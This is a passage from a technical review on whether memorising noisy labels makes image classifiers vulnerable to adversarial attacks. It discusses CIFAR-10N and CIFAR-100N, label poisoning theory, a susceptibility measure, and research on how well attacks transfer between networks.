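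For CIFAR-100N, only one worker labelled each image. Guided by an example picture of each class, the worker chose one of 20 broad groups and then a class within it. The final class was wrong for 40.20% of images and the broad group for 25.60%. Many errors were between similar classes. For example, about 20% of snake and worm pictures received the other animal's label. For shrews, streetcars and pine trees, the most common answer was a wrong class. Some answers counted as wrong are arguably right, such as "man" for a picture of a man holding a flatfish, which CIFAR-100 labels "flatfish".

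The mistakes also depend on the individual image, not only on its class. Wei and colleagues split each CIFAR-10 class into five clusters of images that a network represents similarly, then counted the wrong labels in each cluster. They did the same with artificial noise that confused each pair of classes at the same overall rate as the human labels but ignored the individual images. The artificial noise was much the same in every cluster, while the human noise varied. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the two kinds of noise were the same (p ≈ 10⁻³⁶). Theorem 2, the guarantee that covers every interpolating classifier, assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong, so it does not apply to noise like this.

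### Attacking networks that fitted human mistakes

Paleka and Sanyal trained ResNet34 networks on three versions each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 until they fit every training label: one with the original labels, one with human labels, and one with uniformly random noise at the same rate as the human noise. That rate was about 9% for CIFAR-10, where they used the aggregate labels, and about 40% for CIFAR-100. They describe both sets of human labels as majority votes, but each CIFAR-100 label is the choice of a single worker. They then attacked each network using PGD with ℓ∞ budgets from 0.001 to 0.01 (about 2.5/255).

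Uniform noise led to a higher adversarial error than human noise on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, the network that had fitted the human labels was almost as robust as the one trained on the original labels.

The human-noise and uniform-noise networks had the same noise level, and because both interpolated their training data, both had memorised all of their mislabelled images. So neither the noise level nor the proportion memorised can explain the difference in their vulnerability. The difference must depend on which images had wrong labels, or on which wrong labels they had.

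Adversarial error includes mistakes on unaltered images, so differences in ordinary accuracy could distort the comparison. Wei and colleagues also trained ResNet34 networks on these labels, and the networks' test accuracies give some idea of how large the distortion could be.

| Training labels | CIFAR-10 (aggregate) | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.92% | 76.70% |
| Human | 87.77% | 55.50% |
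| Artificial, with the same class confusions | 92.12% | 56.70% |

If Paleka and Sanyal's CIFAR-100 networks were about as accurate as Wei and colleagues', the human-noise network would have misclassified about 21 percentage points more of the unaltered test images than the clean-label network. Ordinary mistakes could then account for much of the gap between the two under weak attacks. On CIFAR-10, the difference would be about five points, so a human-noise network that was "almost as robust" overall would have had little, if any, added vulnerability. These accuracies are only a rough guide because Wei and colleagues did not set out to train every network to interpolation.

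Paleka and Sanyal's uniform noise differs from human noise in both the images affected and the wrong classes assigned, and they did not include a control to separate the two. The artificial noise in the table's last row could provide one, because it has the human pattern of confusion between classes but spreads it over randomly chosen images. If a network trained on that noise were as vulnerable to attack as one trained on uniform noise, the choice of images would be the likely cause of the difference in vulnerability between human and uniform noise.

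### Mistakes on rare images

Paleka and Sanyal think the difference comes from which images people mislabel. They suggest that people mostly mislabel unusual images in the "long tail" of the data, which is made up of many small groups that lie far from each other. Few new images would then be close enough to a mislabelled one to be at risk.

Their Proposition 6 makes this precise with data on a number line. The data fill A + B separate intervals, each half a unit long, with half-unit gaps between them. Half of the data are spread evenly over the first A intervals, and the other half over the remaining B. B is far larger than A, so each of the A intervals is common and each of the B intervals is rare. The true label is 0 everywhere. The proposition compares two kinds of noise:

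- Uniform noise flips every label with probability η.
- Tail noise flips labels in the rare intervals with probability 2η and leaves the common ones alone.

Uniform noise and tail noise produce the same number of wrong labels on average. When the training set size is roughly proportional to A, every classifier that interpolates the uniform noise has a substantial adversarial error. For the tail noise, at least one interpolating classifier has an adversarial error only of order A/B.

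In an example with 10 common intervals, 100,000 rare ones, η = 10% and an attack budget of 0.1, the common intervals divide into 50 pieces, each 0.1 wide and holding 1% of the data. About 6,900 training examples are enough to give a 95% chance that uniform noise puts a wrong label in every piece. An attacker can then fool any interpolating classifier on all the common data, so the classifier's adversarial error is at least 50%. Tail noise produces the same number of wrong labels, about 690, but all in rare intervals. A classifier that is wrong only at those exact points is vulnerable in at most 690 rare intervals, which together hold about 0.35% of the data.

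The robust classifier in this example is artificial, like the one in Proposition 4. If a trained network misclassifies a wide region around each wrong label it fits, a labelling error on a rare image could still make common images vulnerable. Proposition 6 therefore shows that label noise on rare images can be harmless, but only the CIFAR-10 result suggests that human label noise is nearly harmless.

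Paleka and Sanyal support the long-tail explanation with memorisation scores, which measure how much better networks predict an example's label when that example is in their training data. In CIFAR-10, the images that people had mislabelled had a higher average score than images in general. They treat the score as a measure of how unusual an image is. This makes sense only if the score is for the image's correct label, because a wrong label gives even a typical image a high score. Even with correct labels, the evidence is indirect. It shows that the mislabelled images are harder to predict from the rest of the data, but not how many test images lie near them.

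### Random flips against deliberately chosen ones

If wrong labels in the tail do little harm, someone who wanted to make a classifier vulnerable, whom Paleka and Sanyal call the poisoner, would put them where the data are dense. Their Theorem 5 limits how much more vulnerable the poisoner can make the classifier than random label noise would.

The poisoner adds ηm wrongly labelled points to a training set, wherever in the data's range they will do most damage. The other m − ηm examples are random and correctly labelled. Random noise instead flips each label in a training set of T examples with probability η. For each kind of noise, let R be the lowest adversarial error that any interpolating classifier can achieve. If T is at least of order m log m, then

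R(random noise, budget 2ρ) ≥ ½ × R(poisoner, budget ρ)

provided the poisoner can force an error that does not shrink towards zero.

The proof starts from the small balls of radius ρ around the poisoner's points, which contain all the inputs those points put at risk. As in the proof of Theorem 2, the sparsest balls can be discarded, and the rest still contain at least half of these inputs. Random noise then only has to put a wrong label somewhere in each remaining ball. Paleka and Sanyal explain on their poster that a poisoned point does harm only in a dense region, and random noise will reach such regions anyway.

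Random flips require a larger training set because they often land in balls that already have a wrong label. Hitting each of 100 equally likely balls at least once takes about 519 random flips on average, whereas the poisoner needs 100. For 4,500 balls, about the number of wrong labels in the aggregate CIFAR-10N set, random flipping takes about nine times as many flips as poisoning. The budget doubles because the random wrong label may be on the opposite side of a ball from the attacked input, up to 2ρ away.

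Doubling the budget is a large concession for images. Even counting only the 98 main directions of CIFAR-10 images, it increases the volume within the attacker's reach by a factor of about 3 × 10²⁹. The condition on the poisoner is also hard to meet, because a few thousand well-chosen wrong labels probably can't force much error on every classifier that interpolates CIFAR-10. Such a classifier could be wrong at those exact images and nowhere else. So the theorem doesn't rule out a poisoner doing far more damage to an actual neural network than random noise does.

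Paleka and Sanyal cite some evidence from practice by Lu and colleagues, who found that on some datasets, deliberate poisoning reduced test accuracy about as much as uniform noise did. But they measured accuracy on unaltered images, and the success of adversarial attacks could follow a different pattern.

### Mistakes that networks can learn as a pattern

A second explanation is that networks don't need to memorise many human mistakes individually. In *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise*, Lim, Larson and Leach (2025) studied label memorisation in CIFAR-10N and found that networks learn more human mistakes than synthetic ones without memorising them. This can happen when people mislabel many similar pictures in the same way, so the network can learn the mistake from the other examples.

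*AlleNoise* (2024) provides similar evidence from text. It introduces a large text-classification dataset with real-world wrong labels and measures how often networks reproduce such labels on validation examples. The rate was higher for real-world wrong labels than for synthetic ones, and was only 2 to 8% for two of the synthetic kinds. Because the validation examples were not in the training set, the networks must have learned a pattern in the mistakes, although *AlleNoise* calls this memorisation.

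Noise that depends only on an image's true class has no such pattern. Baygorrea and Gomes point out that once the true class is known, the image contains no further information about the wrong label. A network can fit these labels exactly only by memorising them one by one.

Random and human labelling mistakes could create different weaknesses in a network. To fit a random "frog" label on an ordinary truck picture, the network has to create a small "frog" region among correctly labelled trucks, which an attacker may be able to exploit. If workers label most small trucks "automobile", however, the network can fit these labels by moving its existing boundary between trucks and automobiles to put small trucks on the automobile side. It will then misclassify new pictures of small trucks even without an attack, but typical trucks may be about as far from a boundary as before.

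This explanation and the long-tail one predict different effects on test accuracy. If human mistakes were confined to isolated, rare images, they should reduce accuracy only slightly, because few test images would resemble those images. If networks learn the mistakes as patterns, they should repeat them on similar test images. Wei and colleagues' CIFAR-10 accuracies fit the second prediction better. Human noise reduced test accuracy by about five points, but artificial noise with the same class confusions reduced it by less than one.

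Wei and colleagues conclude that networks memorise more easily when they train on human labels, which seems to contradict Lim and colleagues' finding. But they count an image as memorised whenever the network gives any class a probability above 95%. A network could easily reach that threshold by learning a common human mistake as a pattern, so their result doesn't show whether the network memorised the labels or learned a pattern.

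The high memorisation scores are compatible with both explanations too. A truck that looks like a car is hard to label correctly unless the network has trained on that picture, so its true label gets a high score. A network trained only on other pictures can easily predict "automobile" because of the same resemblance, so the wrong label gets a low score. Such a truck need not be rare or far from other images.

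## Comparing many CIFAR-10 models trained on the same level of noise

The experiments described so far each compare a few networks. Forouzesh and colleagues trained a wide variety of networks on the same noisy version of CIFAR-10 and found no sign that the ones that had memorised more wrong labels were easier to attack. However, this was a side experiment in a study about something else, and the networks differed in many ways besides memorisation.

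### Susceptibility to noisy labels

The study mainly aimed to estimate how far a network has memorised wrong labels without knowing which labels are wrong. Forouzesh and colleagues started by testing how quickly a trained network fits a new wrong label. They trained one GoogLeNet on the original CIFAR-10 labels and another with half the labels redrawn, then trained each further on a single picture of a deer labelled "cat". The network trained on noisy labels fitted the wrong label after two steps, while the other took 99. The difference remained when they adjusted the noisy-label network's confidence so that both networks were equally well calibrated.

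Their measure, called susceptibility and written ζ, turns this test into a running average:

ζ(t) = (1/t) × Σ [Φ̃(W(τ)) − Φ̃(W̃(τ+1))], summed from τ = 1 to t

Here Φ̃ is the loss on a small batch of images with random labels, W(τ) is the network's parameters at time τ, and W̃(τ+1) is its parameters after one training step on that batch. The calculation goes like this:

1. Take a batch of images, usually 128, and give each a label drawn at random from all the classes.
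2. Train the network for one epoch on its ordinary training set.
3. Measure its loss on the random batch.
4. Train a copy of the network for one step on the random batch, and measure the loss again.
5. Add the fall in loss to the running average, discard the copy, and return to step 2.

If the loss falls by 0.01, 0.03 and 0.11 over the first three epochs, ζ(3) is 0.05. A high value means that a single step moves the network noticeably towards arbitrary labels. The random batch never influences the network itself, and the calculation needs no correct labels.

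Forouzesh and colleagues support ζ with a theorem about two-layer networks. The theorem requires the network's width to grow at least as the ninth power of the number of training images. They used it to calculate bounds on the loss for 1,000 MNIST images. After the same number of steps on random labels, the bounds were lower for networks that had first trained at a higher noise level. But this compares networks trained at different noise levels, so it doesn't establish that ζ can rank networks trained at the same level. The evidence for that comes from experiments in which they correlated ζ with accuracy on the noisy subset.

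| Dataset and share of labels redrawn | Networks compared | Correlation with ζ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50% | Various designs | 0.884 |
| CIFAR-10, 50% | One five-layer network, trained in three ways | 0.636 |
| CIFAR-10, 10% | Various designs | 0.634 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% | MobileNet and ShuffleNetV2 in various widths | 0.749 |
| CIFAR-100, 10% | Various designs | 0.849 |
| MNIST, 50% | Two learning-rate schedules | 0.89 and 0.772 |

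The correlation of 0.884 is strong, and two other measures did much worse on CIFAR-10 at the same noise level. One of them, the drop in training accuracy after randomising a further 25% of the labels, had a slight correlation in the wrong direction. But the correlation for ζ was only 0.636 when the network design stayed the same, so some of the 0.884 may come from differences between designs. Some may also come from training time, because the comparison follows networks through training, during which both quantities can rise.

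The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, also affects ζ. A larger step on the random batch will usually lower the loss more, so ζ can differ between two networks that have memorised equally many wrong labels. Averaging over all of training prevents ζ from vanishing when a schedule reduces the learning rate to almost zero, but doesn't correct for different starting rates. Accuracy on the noisy subset is therefore the better measure of memorisation when the true labels are available, as they are for CIFAR-10.

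### The networks

Forouzesh and colleagues list 14 families of network for their CIFAR-10 experiments, from a plain five-layer convolutional network to DenseNet and EfficientNet. Four of the families come in several widths, making 29 designs in all. The other options are:

- six learning rates, from 0.001 to 0.5
- three schedules that vary the learning rate during training, or no schedule
- momentum of 0 or 0.9, which sets how much of each update carries over into the next
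- four methods intended to limit overfitting or memorisation, including Mixup, which trains the network on blends of two images and their labels

Every network trained for 200 epochs. Half the labels were redrawn from all ten classes, so about 22,500 of the 50,000 were wrong. Even without the four special training methods, the options allow 1,392 combinations, and the study doesn't report how many of these it used.

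The designs differed greatly in how much they memorised. Accuracy on the noisy subset rose sharply during training for DenseNet and GoogLeNet, but it did not for MobileNet and EfficientNet, even by the end. In this collection, knowing how much a network has memorised therefore also gives some information about its design.

Overall accuracy did not fully explain memorisation either. Forouzesh and colleagues divided the networks into four groups according to whether their training accuracy and ζ were above or below average. The last column below shows the calculated adversarial error if an attack overturned exactly half of the correct predictions in every group.

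| Training accuracy | ζ | Average test accuracy | Adversarial error if half of correct predictions are overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 76.0% | 62% |
| High | High | 70.6% | 65% |
| Low | Low | 52.5% | 74% |
| Low | High | 58.2% | 71% |

The low-ζ networks include both the most accurate group and the least accurate one, which had learned little from any of the labels. When the researchers removed the half of the networks and training stages with the highest ζ, the correlation between training accuracy and test accuracy rose from 0.608 to 0.951. In the remaining half, higher training accuracy mostly came from fitting correct labels.

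### No correlation with SimBA's success rate

To test robustness, Forouzesh and colleagues ran SimBA for 1,000 iterations on networks trained at this noise level. They plotted the attack's success rate against accuracy on the noisy subset and against ζ, and saw no correlation in either plot. Some networks withstood the attack well but performed poorly when trained on noisy labels, and others did the reverse.

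SimBA queries the target network, so it could have found weaknesses that memorised labels had created in that network alone. It uses no surrogate model, so the results are not evidence about transfer-based attacks.

SimBA could still have missed some weaknesses caused by memorised labels. It keeps only changes that lower the true class's probability, so it may never reach a small misclassified region if the surrounding probabilities don't lead there. It also stops at the first misclassification it finds. If an image is already close to an ordinary class boundary, SimBA will probably cross that boundary, and a weakness caused by a memorised label won't affect the success rate. Running PGD on the same networks and recording the smallest successful perturbation would help rule out the first problem, but not the second.

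The second plot adds little independent evidence. Since ζ and accuracy on the noisy subset were strongly correlated with each other, a lack of correlation with one makes a strong correlation with the other less likely.

Keeping the noise level fixed strengthens this comparison because every network had the same number of correct labels to learn from. If memorisation had been the main influence on vulnerability, a trend should have been visible, unless nearly all the networks had similar success rates. The result is therefore good evidence against using accuracy on the noisy subset alone to predict which of several very different networks SimBA will fool most often. It is much weaker evidence about whether memorising more wrong labels would make a given network more vulnerable.

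### Missing details

Neither version of the paper gives enough detail to judge how large an effect the experiment could have detected. Forouzesh's doctoral thesis, *Deep Learning Generalization with Limited and Noisy Labels* (2023), includes the same experiment but adds none of the missing details.

| Detail not stated | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Number of networks plotted | With few networks, a moderate correlation could easily go unseen |
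| Correlation coefficient | "No correlation" could mean 0.02 or 0.2 |
| SimBA's step size | It determines how far 1,000 iterations can change an image |
| Perturbation budget | A generous one could let SimBA fool almost every network |
| Images attacked | Including images already misclassified would mix ordinary mistakes into the success rate |

Comparing more networks makes the estimated correlation much more precise. If the measured correlation were zero, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.63 to 0.63 with ten independent networks, −0.36 to 0.36 with 30, and −0.20 to 0.20 with 100. Networks that share a design are not fully independent, so the true uncertainty would probably be larger.

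The step size matters just as much. With pixel values between 0 and 1, 1,000 accepted steps give an ℓ2 distance of about 0.3 for a step size of 0.01 and 6.3 for a step size of 0.2. For comparison, changing every value by the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 gives a distance of 1.7. The same 1,000 iterations could therefore produce a faint perturbation or a very large one. Forouzesh and colleagues describe some networks as robust, so the success rates must have varied somewhat, but the paper doesn't report the range.

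The choice of images to attack could hide an effect or create a false one. In the table of four groups, the two low-ζ groups would differ by 12 points in adversarial error even if the attack were equally effective against both, and that difference could easily hide a smaller effect of memorisation. If all four groups were the same size, the low-ζ and high-ζ networks would both average about 68%, so ordinary mistakes alone would produce no overall difference. If Forouzesh and colleagues attacked only correctly classified images, this problem disappears, but some inaccurate networks may then have looked robust because they were attacked mainly on easy images.

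Training methods such as Mixup also complicate the comparison, because they can change both how much a network memorises and how confident it is, and its confidence can affect SimBA's success rate.

### How differences between designs can hide an effect

Suppose memorising more wrong labels always makes a network easier to attack, but designs that tend to memorise more are also slightly more robust for some other reason. The made-up example below has three designs, each trained in three ways.

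| Design | Accuracy on the noisy subset | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10%, 20%, 30% | 66%, 72%, 78% |
| B | 40%, 50%, 60% | 64%, 70%, 76% |
| C | 70%, 80%, 90% | 62%, 68%, 74% |

Within each design, the success rate rises by six points for every ten points of memorisation, a perfect correlation, but across all nine networks the correlation is exactly zero. The designs' average success rates are 72%, 70% and 68%. These small differences are enough to cancel the effect because memorisation varies more between designs than among the three versions of each design.

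The effect reappears if each network is compared only with others of the same design. In the example, subtracting each design's averages from its three results gives a correlation of 1. The example is extreme, and the published results don't show that real designs cancel the effect so completely. Differences between designs could also produce a correlation where memorisation has no effect. The learning rate, schedule and special training methods can hide or create a correlation in the same way, since each may affect both robustness and memorisation.

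Adversarial training can strongly affect both a network's robustness and how many training labels it fits. Sanyal and colleagues found that strengthening the adversary lowered ResNet-50's training accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 labels from 99.98% to 86.03%. A comparison that mixed ordinary and adversarially trained networks could therefore find that the robust networks fit fewer labels, even if fitting the labels hadn't made the others vulnerable. Forouzesh and colleagues don't list adversarial training among their methods, so their comparison probably avoids this problem.

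### Wrong labels that every network has fitted

The comparison could also miss an effect that levels off early. A network with 20% accuracy on the noisy subset has fitted about 4,500 wrong labels, and one with 90% has fitted about 20,250. If the first few thousand cause most of the increase in vulnerability, the two networks could be about equally vulnerable, and both much more vulnerable than one trained on clean labels. The covering-number theorems allow for this, because a single fitted wrong label is enough to put a whole cell of the data at risk.

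Forouzesh and colleagues plot only networks trained with half the labels redrawn, so they have no baseline of networks trained on the original labels against which to measure this common effect. Their result is therefore compatible with Sanyal and colleagues' finding that networks were more vulnerable at higher noise levels. The two studies also used different attacks and measures of success.

### Comparing like with like

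Few researchers seem to have followed up on this comparison. Becker and colleagues later reduced memorisation without changing the design, but they attacked only networks trained without added label noise.

Forouzesh and colleagues have already trained 20 networks that would suit a fairer test. They trained four designs (the five-layer network, ResNet, EfficientNet and MobileNet) in five ways each, all on CIFAR-10 with half the labels redrawn, to evaluate ζ as a way of choosing accurate networks. Attacking all 20 and comparing the five versions of each design would keep differences between designs from hiding an effect. Using only test images that all 20 classify correctly would exclude ordinary mistakes. The training methods might still change robustness in ways unrelated to memorisation, so the test would also need several networks trained identically and saved at different stages, alongside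 clean-label networks saved at the same epochs.

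## Do attacks that exploit memorised labels carry over to other models?

SimBA could exploit weaknesses that only one of Forouzesh and colleagues' networks had, but a transfer-based attack works only on weaknesses that the surrogate and target share. A transfer-based attack is therefore a poor measure of a network's total vulnerability, but it can help to show where a weakness comes from. Patterns that any network would learn from CIFAR-10 should make nearly every network vulnerable in the same way, while a memorised wrong label might affect only networks trained on that label, or even just one of them.

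As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a test of whether attacks transfer when the surrogate or target model was trained on noisy labels. The closest evidence comes from a 2019 debate about why attacks transfer and from later work on how to train a good surrogate.

### What a linear model predicts

In the linear models that Hao and Zhang studied, the fit with the smallest parameters is θ̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y, where the rows of X are the training inputs and y is the list of labels. The part of θ̂ that fits the random label errors, ξ, is Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ξ. An attacker exploits the fitted noise by moving an input in this direction.

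The formula depends only on the training data, so two models trained on the same inputs and the same noisy labels are identical, and every attack on one works on the other. If the inputs are the same but the label errors are drawn independently, the two error-fitting directions are nearly perpendicular. With 50,000 examples in the benign overfitting setting, the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 0.004 (roughly 1/√n). A perturbation aimed at one model's fitted noise would therefore hardly affect the other.

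In this case the weakness is a property of the training set. But neural networks start from random parameters, so two networks could memorise the same wrong label in such different ways that an attack exploiting it in one would fail on the other.

### Faint patterns that help classification

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that attacks work by altering faint patterns that help to classify images. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled −1 and 1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, meaning that the average of y · f(x) over images x with labels y is above zero. It is robust if this average stays above zero after an attacker has made the most harmful change allowed to each image. A useful feature that fails this test is a "non-robust feature".

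To show that networks use such features, they built a training set whose labels look wrong to a person:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a target class for each training image.
3. Use PGD to alter the image, within an ℓ2 distance of 0.5, so that the network assigns it to the target class.
4. Label the altered image with the target class.
5. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

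With randomly chosen target classes, the new network scored 63.3% on the test set. A network trained on unaltered images with random labels scores about 10%, so the new network must have learned mostly from the perturbations. In a harder version, the target was always the next class in the list, so every cat was labelled "deer". A network that learned from what people can see in these pictures would get almost every test image wrong, but the new network scored 43.7%.

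If different networks learn many of the same faint patterns, attacks that alter those patterns should transfer between them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the next-class dataset. Attacks on the original network transferred more often to the designs that scored higher on the test set.

These labels are wrong but not random, because the perturbation in each image predicts its label. A network can therefore fit them by learning a pattern, without having to memorise each one. The experiment gives strong evidence that non-robust features exist, but it doesn't test the effect of memorising labels.

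### Attacks that work on only one network

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that networks also have weaknesses they don't share. He attacked a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 while using ten other ResNet18s to steer the attack away from shared weaknesses. For an image x with true class y and target class t, the attack lowers

L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y)

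Here L is the loss, f is the attacked network and the fᵢ are the other ten. The first term pushes f towards the target class, while the second keeps the others on the true class. Nakkiran then tested a newly trained ResNet18 on the altered images. He also used these images to repeat the next-class experiment.

| Attack | Success on attacked network | Success on new network | Test accuracy after training on the altered images |
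|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran's attack, same budget | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| PGD, ℓ2 budget 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% |
| Nakkiran's attack, same budget | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% |

The attack fooled the network it targeted almost every time, but it hardly ever fooled other networks, including one that was not used to build it. Networks trained on the altered images learned almost nothing about the true classes. They mostly predicted the next class, which is what the visible content of their training images had taught them to do.

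All these networks were trained on CIFAR-10's original labels. So even without added label noise, a network can have many weaknesses that other networks don't share, and an attack's failure to transfer is not evidence that it exploits a memorised label. The results also don't show how much ordinary PGD relies on unshared weaknesses, because Nakkiran designed his attack to look for them.

### Adversarial squares

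Nakkiran also built a dataset, "adversarial squares", in which label noise does cause the vulnerability. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 image and is either all black (−1) or all white (1), with random noise of up to 0.1 added to each pixel value. Ten percent of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can separate the two classes perfectly and withstand any change of up to 0.9 per pixel value.

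A ResNet18 trained on 10,000 of these images to 99.9% training accuracy was far more fragile. A change of 0.01 per value flipped its prediction on almost every test image. After one epoch, before it had fitted the wrong labels, the network was robust. Nakkiran reports that the effect requires both pixel noise and label noise, presumably because without pixel noise the network could not distinguish mislabelled squares from the rest.

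This agrees with the toy-MNIST experiment, in which wrong labels did no harm until the network fitted them. The successful perturbations are again too small to turn a test image into a copy of a mislabelled one. Changing all 3,072 values by 0.01 moves an image an ℓ2 distance of 0.55, while the pixel noise in a single image typically has an ℓ2 norm of about 3.2.

Nakkiran reports transfer rates only for the CIFAR-10 networks, so it isn't clear whether attacks on one network trained on the squares would fool another. This would be easy to test. The linear calculation suggests that attacks would transfer much better between networks trained on the same mislabelled squares than between networks trained on separate samples.

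### The original authors' reply

In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept that both kinds of adversarial example exist and say they did not mean to claim that every one comes from a useful feature. They describe the squares as a neat demonstration that overfitting can cause vulnerability too, and note that networks trained on the squares stay robust if there is no label noise or overfitting. Their main point is that removing such "bugs" would leave the vulnerability that comes from useful features.

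They see Nakkiran's CIFAR-10 result as further support for their account of transfer. His perturbations did not transfer to other models, and a new network trained on the perturbed images learned nothing useful from them. This fits the relationship they had found across five network designs.

### Wrong labels that carry information

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned whether the perturbations were needed. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for two epochs, used it to relabel the training images, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered, wrongly labelled images scored 49.7% on the test set. Wallace argues that a trained network's mistakes contain information about what it has learned, so a second network can partly reconstruct the first from them.

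Engstrom and colleagues reply that Wallace's explanation is much the same as their own. If the first network associates green backgrounds with frogs, it will label some horses on grass "frog", and the second network will learn the association from those images. They add that Wallace's explanation cannot account for Nakkiran's dataset. A new network trained on that dataset learned almost nothing about the true classes, even though the labels also matched a trained network's predictions.

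One of Wallace's smaller examples comes closer to memorisation. He gave random labels to 32 points in a plane, trained a small network to fit all 32, and attacked it. He then trained a second network only on the altered points, labelled with the first network's wrong predictions. The second network predicted 23 of the 32 original labels correctly. Guessing would do that well about 1% of the time. Since the original labels were random, the adversarial examples had carried some information about memorised labels from one network to the other.

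This result may not carry over to images. The attack could move a point anywhere within a square 0.24 wide, and 32 such squares together have almost twice the area of the region containing the data. Images have thousands of dimensions and lie much further apart relative to how far an attack can move them.

### Does the feature account rule out memorisation?

This feature account doesn't rule out memorisation as the source of adversarial vulnerability, although the 2024 survey by Wei and colleagues inferred that it does. Ilyas and colleagues state that their findings leave room for other causes, and the squares are a counterexample to the survey's inference. In that example, the classes differ only in a very robust way, yet a network that fits wrong labels becomes extremely vulnerable.

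Much better evidence supports the narrower claim that memorised labels explain little of why ordinary CIFAR-10 networks are vulnerable. Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to make a version of the CIFAR-10 training set that contained mainly robust features. They kept each image's original label, including any that were wrong, and trained a new network on this set in the ordinary way.

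| Training images | No attack | ℓ2 budget 0.25 | ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Rebuilt from an ordinary network's features | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Rebuilt from a robust network's features | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |

Changing the images while keeping the labels raised accuracy under the weaker attack from about 4% to 48%. If CIFAR-10's few wrong labels had been the main cause of vulnerability, the change should have helped much less. The new images may also have affected how the network fitted the wrong labels, but that could hardly explain such a large gain when so few labels are wrong.

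In the first row, the ordinary network already gets every image wrong at a budget of 0.5, so a test of label noise would need a smaller budget.

An attack that transfers to another model may still exploit memorised labels. According to *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (2021), most transfer studies train the surrogate and the target on exactly the same data. Both models have then seen the same wrong labels, so they could share any weakness those labels cause.

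### How altered labels affect a surrogate

Surrogates whose training labels were altered in other ways provide some indirect evidence. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet18 surrogates on CIFAR-10 using several methods and used them to attack networks of other designs. Cutout hides part of each image but leaves its label unchanged. Mixup and CutMix blend two images and their labels. Label smoothing gives the true class a probability of 1 − p and divides p equally among the other classes.

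The table shows how often PGD perturbations with a budget of 8/255 transferred. Each altered method is at its strongest setting unless the table gives p.

| Surrogate's training | Success against VGG16 | Success against DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.4% | 93.0% |
| Cutout | 53.1% | 80.4% |
| Label smoothing, p = 0.1 | 44.8% | 61.8% |
| Label smoothing, p = 0.5 | 46.8% | 63.4% |
| Mixup | 27.6% | 40.7% |
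| CutMix | 15.7% | 22.6% |

All three methods that alter labels reduced transfer more than Cutout did. Zhang, Hu and colleagues attribute much of this to gradient similarity, the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's and the target's loss gradients. Across their CIFAR-10 surrogates, the correlation between gradient similarity and attack success ranged from 0.59 to 0.92, depending on the target and the budget. The surrogate's smoothness, or how slowly its gradient changes around an image, also mattered.

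Label smoothing gives the same average training loss as flipping each label to a random other class with a fixed probability, redrawn every time the network sees the image. The network couldn't memorise these wrong labels because they would keep changing. Label smoothing therefore suggests what label noise does apart from memorisation, and it makes a surrogate considerably worse. If attacks from a noisy-label surrogate also transferred poorly to clean-label targets, memorisation might not be the reason.

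Training the surrogate and target models on the same kind of altered labels does not necessarily help attacks carry over. Against a label-smoothed VGG16, attacks built on an ordinary surrogate succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 47% for attacks built on a label-smoothed surrogate.

*Boosting the Adversarial Transferability of Surrogate Models with Dark Knowledge* (2022) reports that soft labels can help attacks transfer, if the surrogate model trains on another network's predicted probabilities. These probabilities show, for example, which handwritten 2s look like 3s. Uniform smoothing and random label flips contain no such information.

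Altering the labels used to train a target network can also make white-box attacks understate its vulnerability. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that a network trained with heavy label smoothing was vulnerable to perturbations computed on an ordinary network, even though its own gradients usually pointed white-box attacks in the wrong direction. White-box results on noisy-label networks would need to be checked with transferred perturbations too.

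### When to stop training the surrogate

Attacks also transfer less well if the surrogate trains for too long. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) reports that partly trained surrogates produce attacks that transfer better. Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023), in *Going Further*, trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs and tested its attacks on ten other networks. Transfer to each network peaked between epochs 51 and 55 and was lower by the end of training.

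This decline seems to depend on the learning rate rather than on memorising wrong labels, although networks also do that late in training. The surrogates had no added label noise. Transfer rose suddenly when Gubri and colleagues cut the learning rate, whichever epoch they chose, and levelled off without a peak when they kept the rate constant.

They think that after the learning rate is cut, the network gradually settles into a "sharp" solution, where small changes to its parameters greatly raise the loss, and that what it has learned becomes too specific to that network. A training method that avoids sharp solutions improved transfer by up to 28.8 percentage points over early stopping. Memorisation may still contribute, since a low learning rate may also help a network fit the details of individual images. Training clean-label and noisy-label surrogates on the same schedule would show whether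 wrong labels make transfer decline more steeply.

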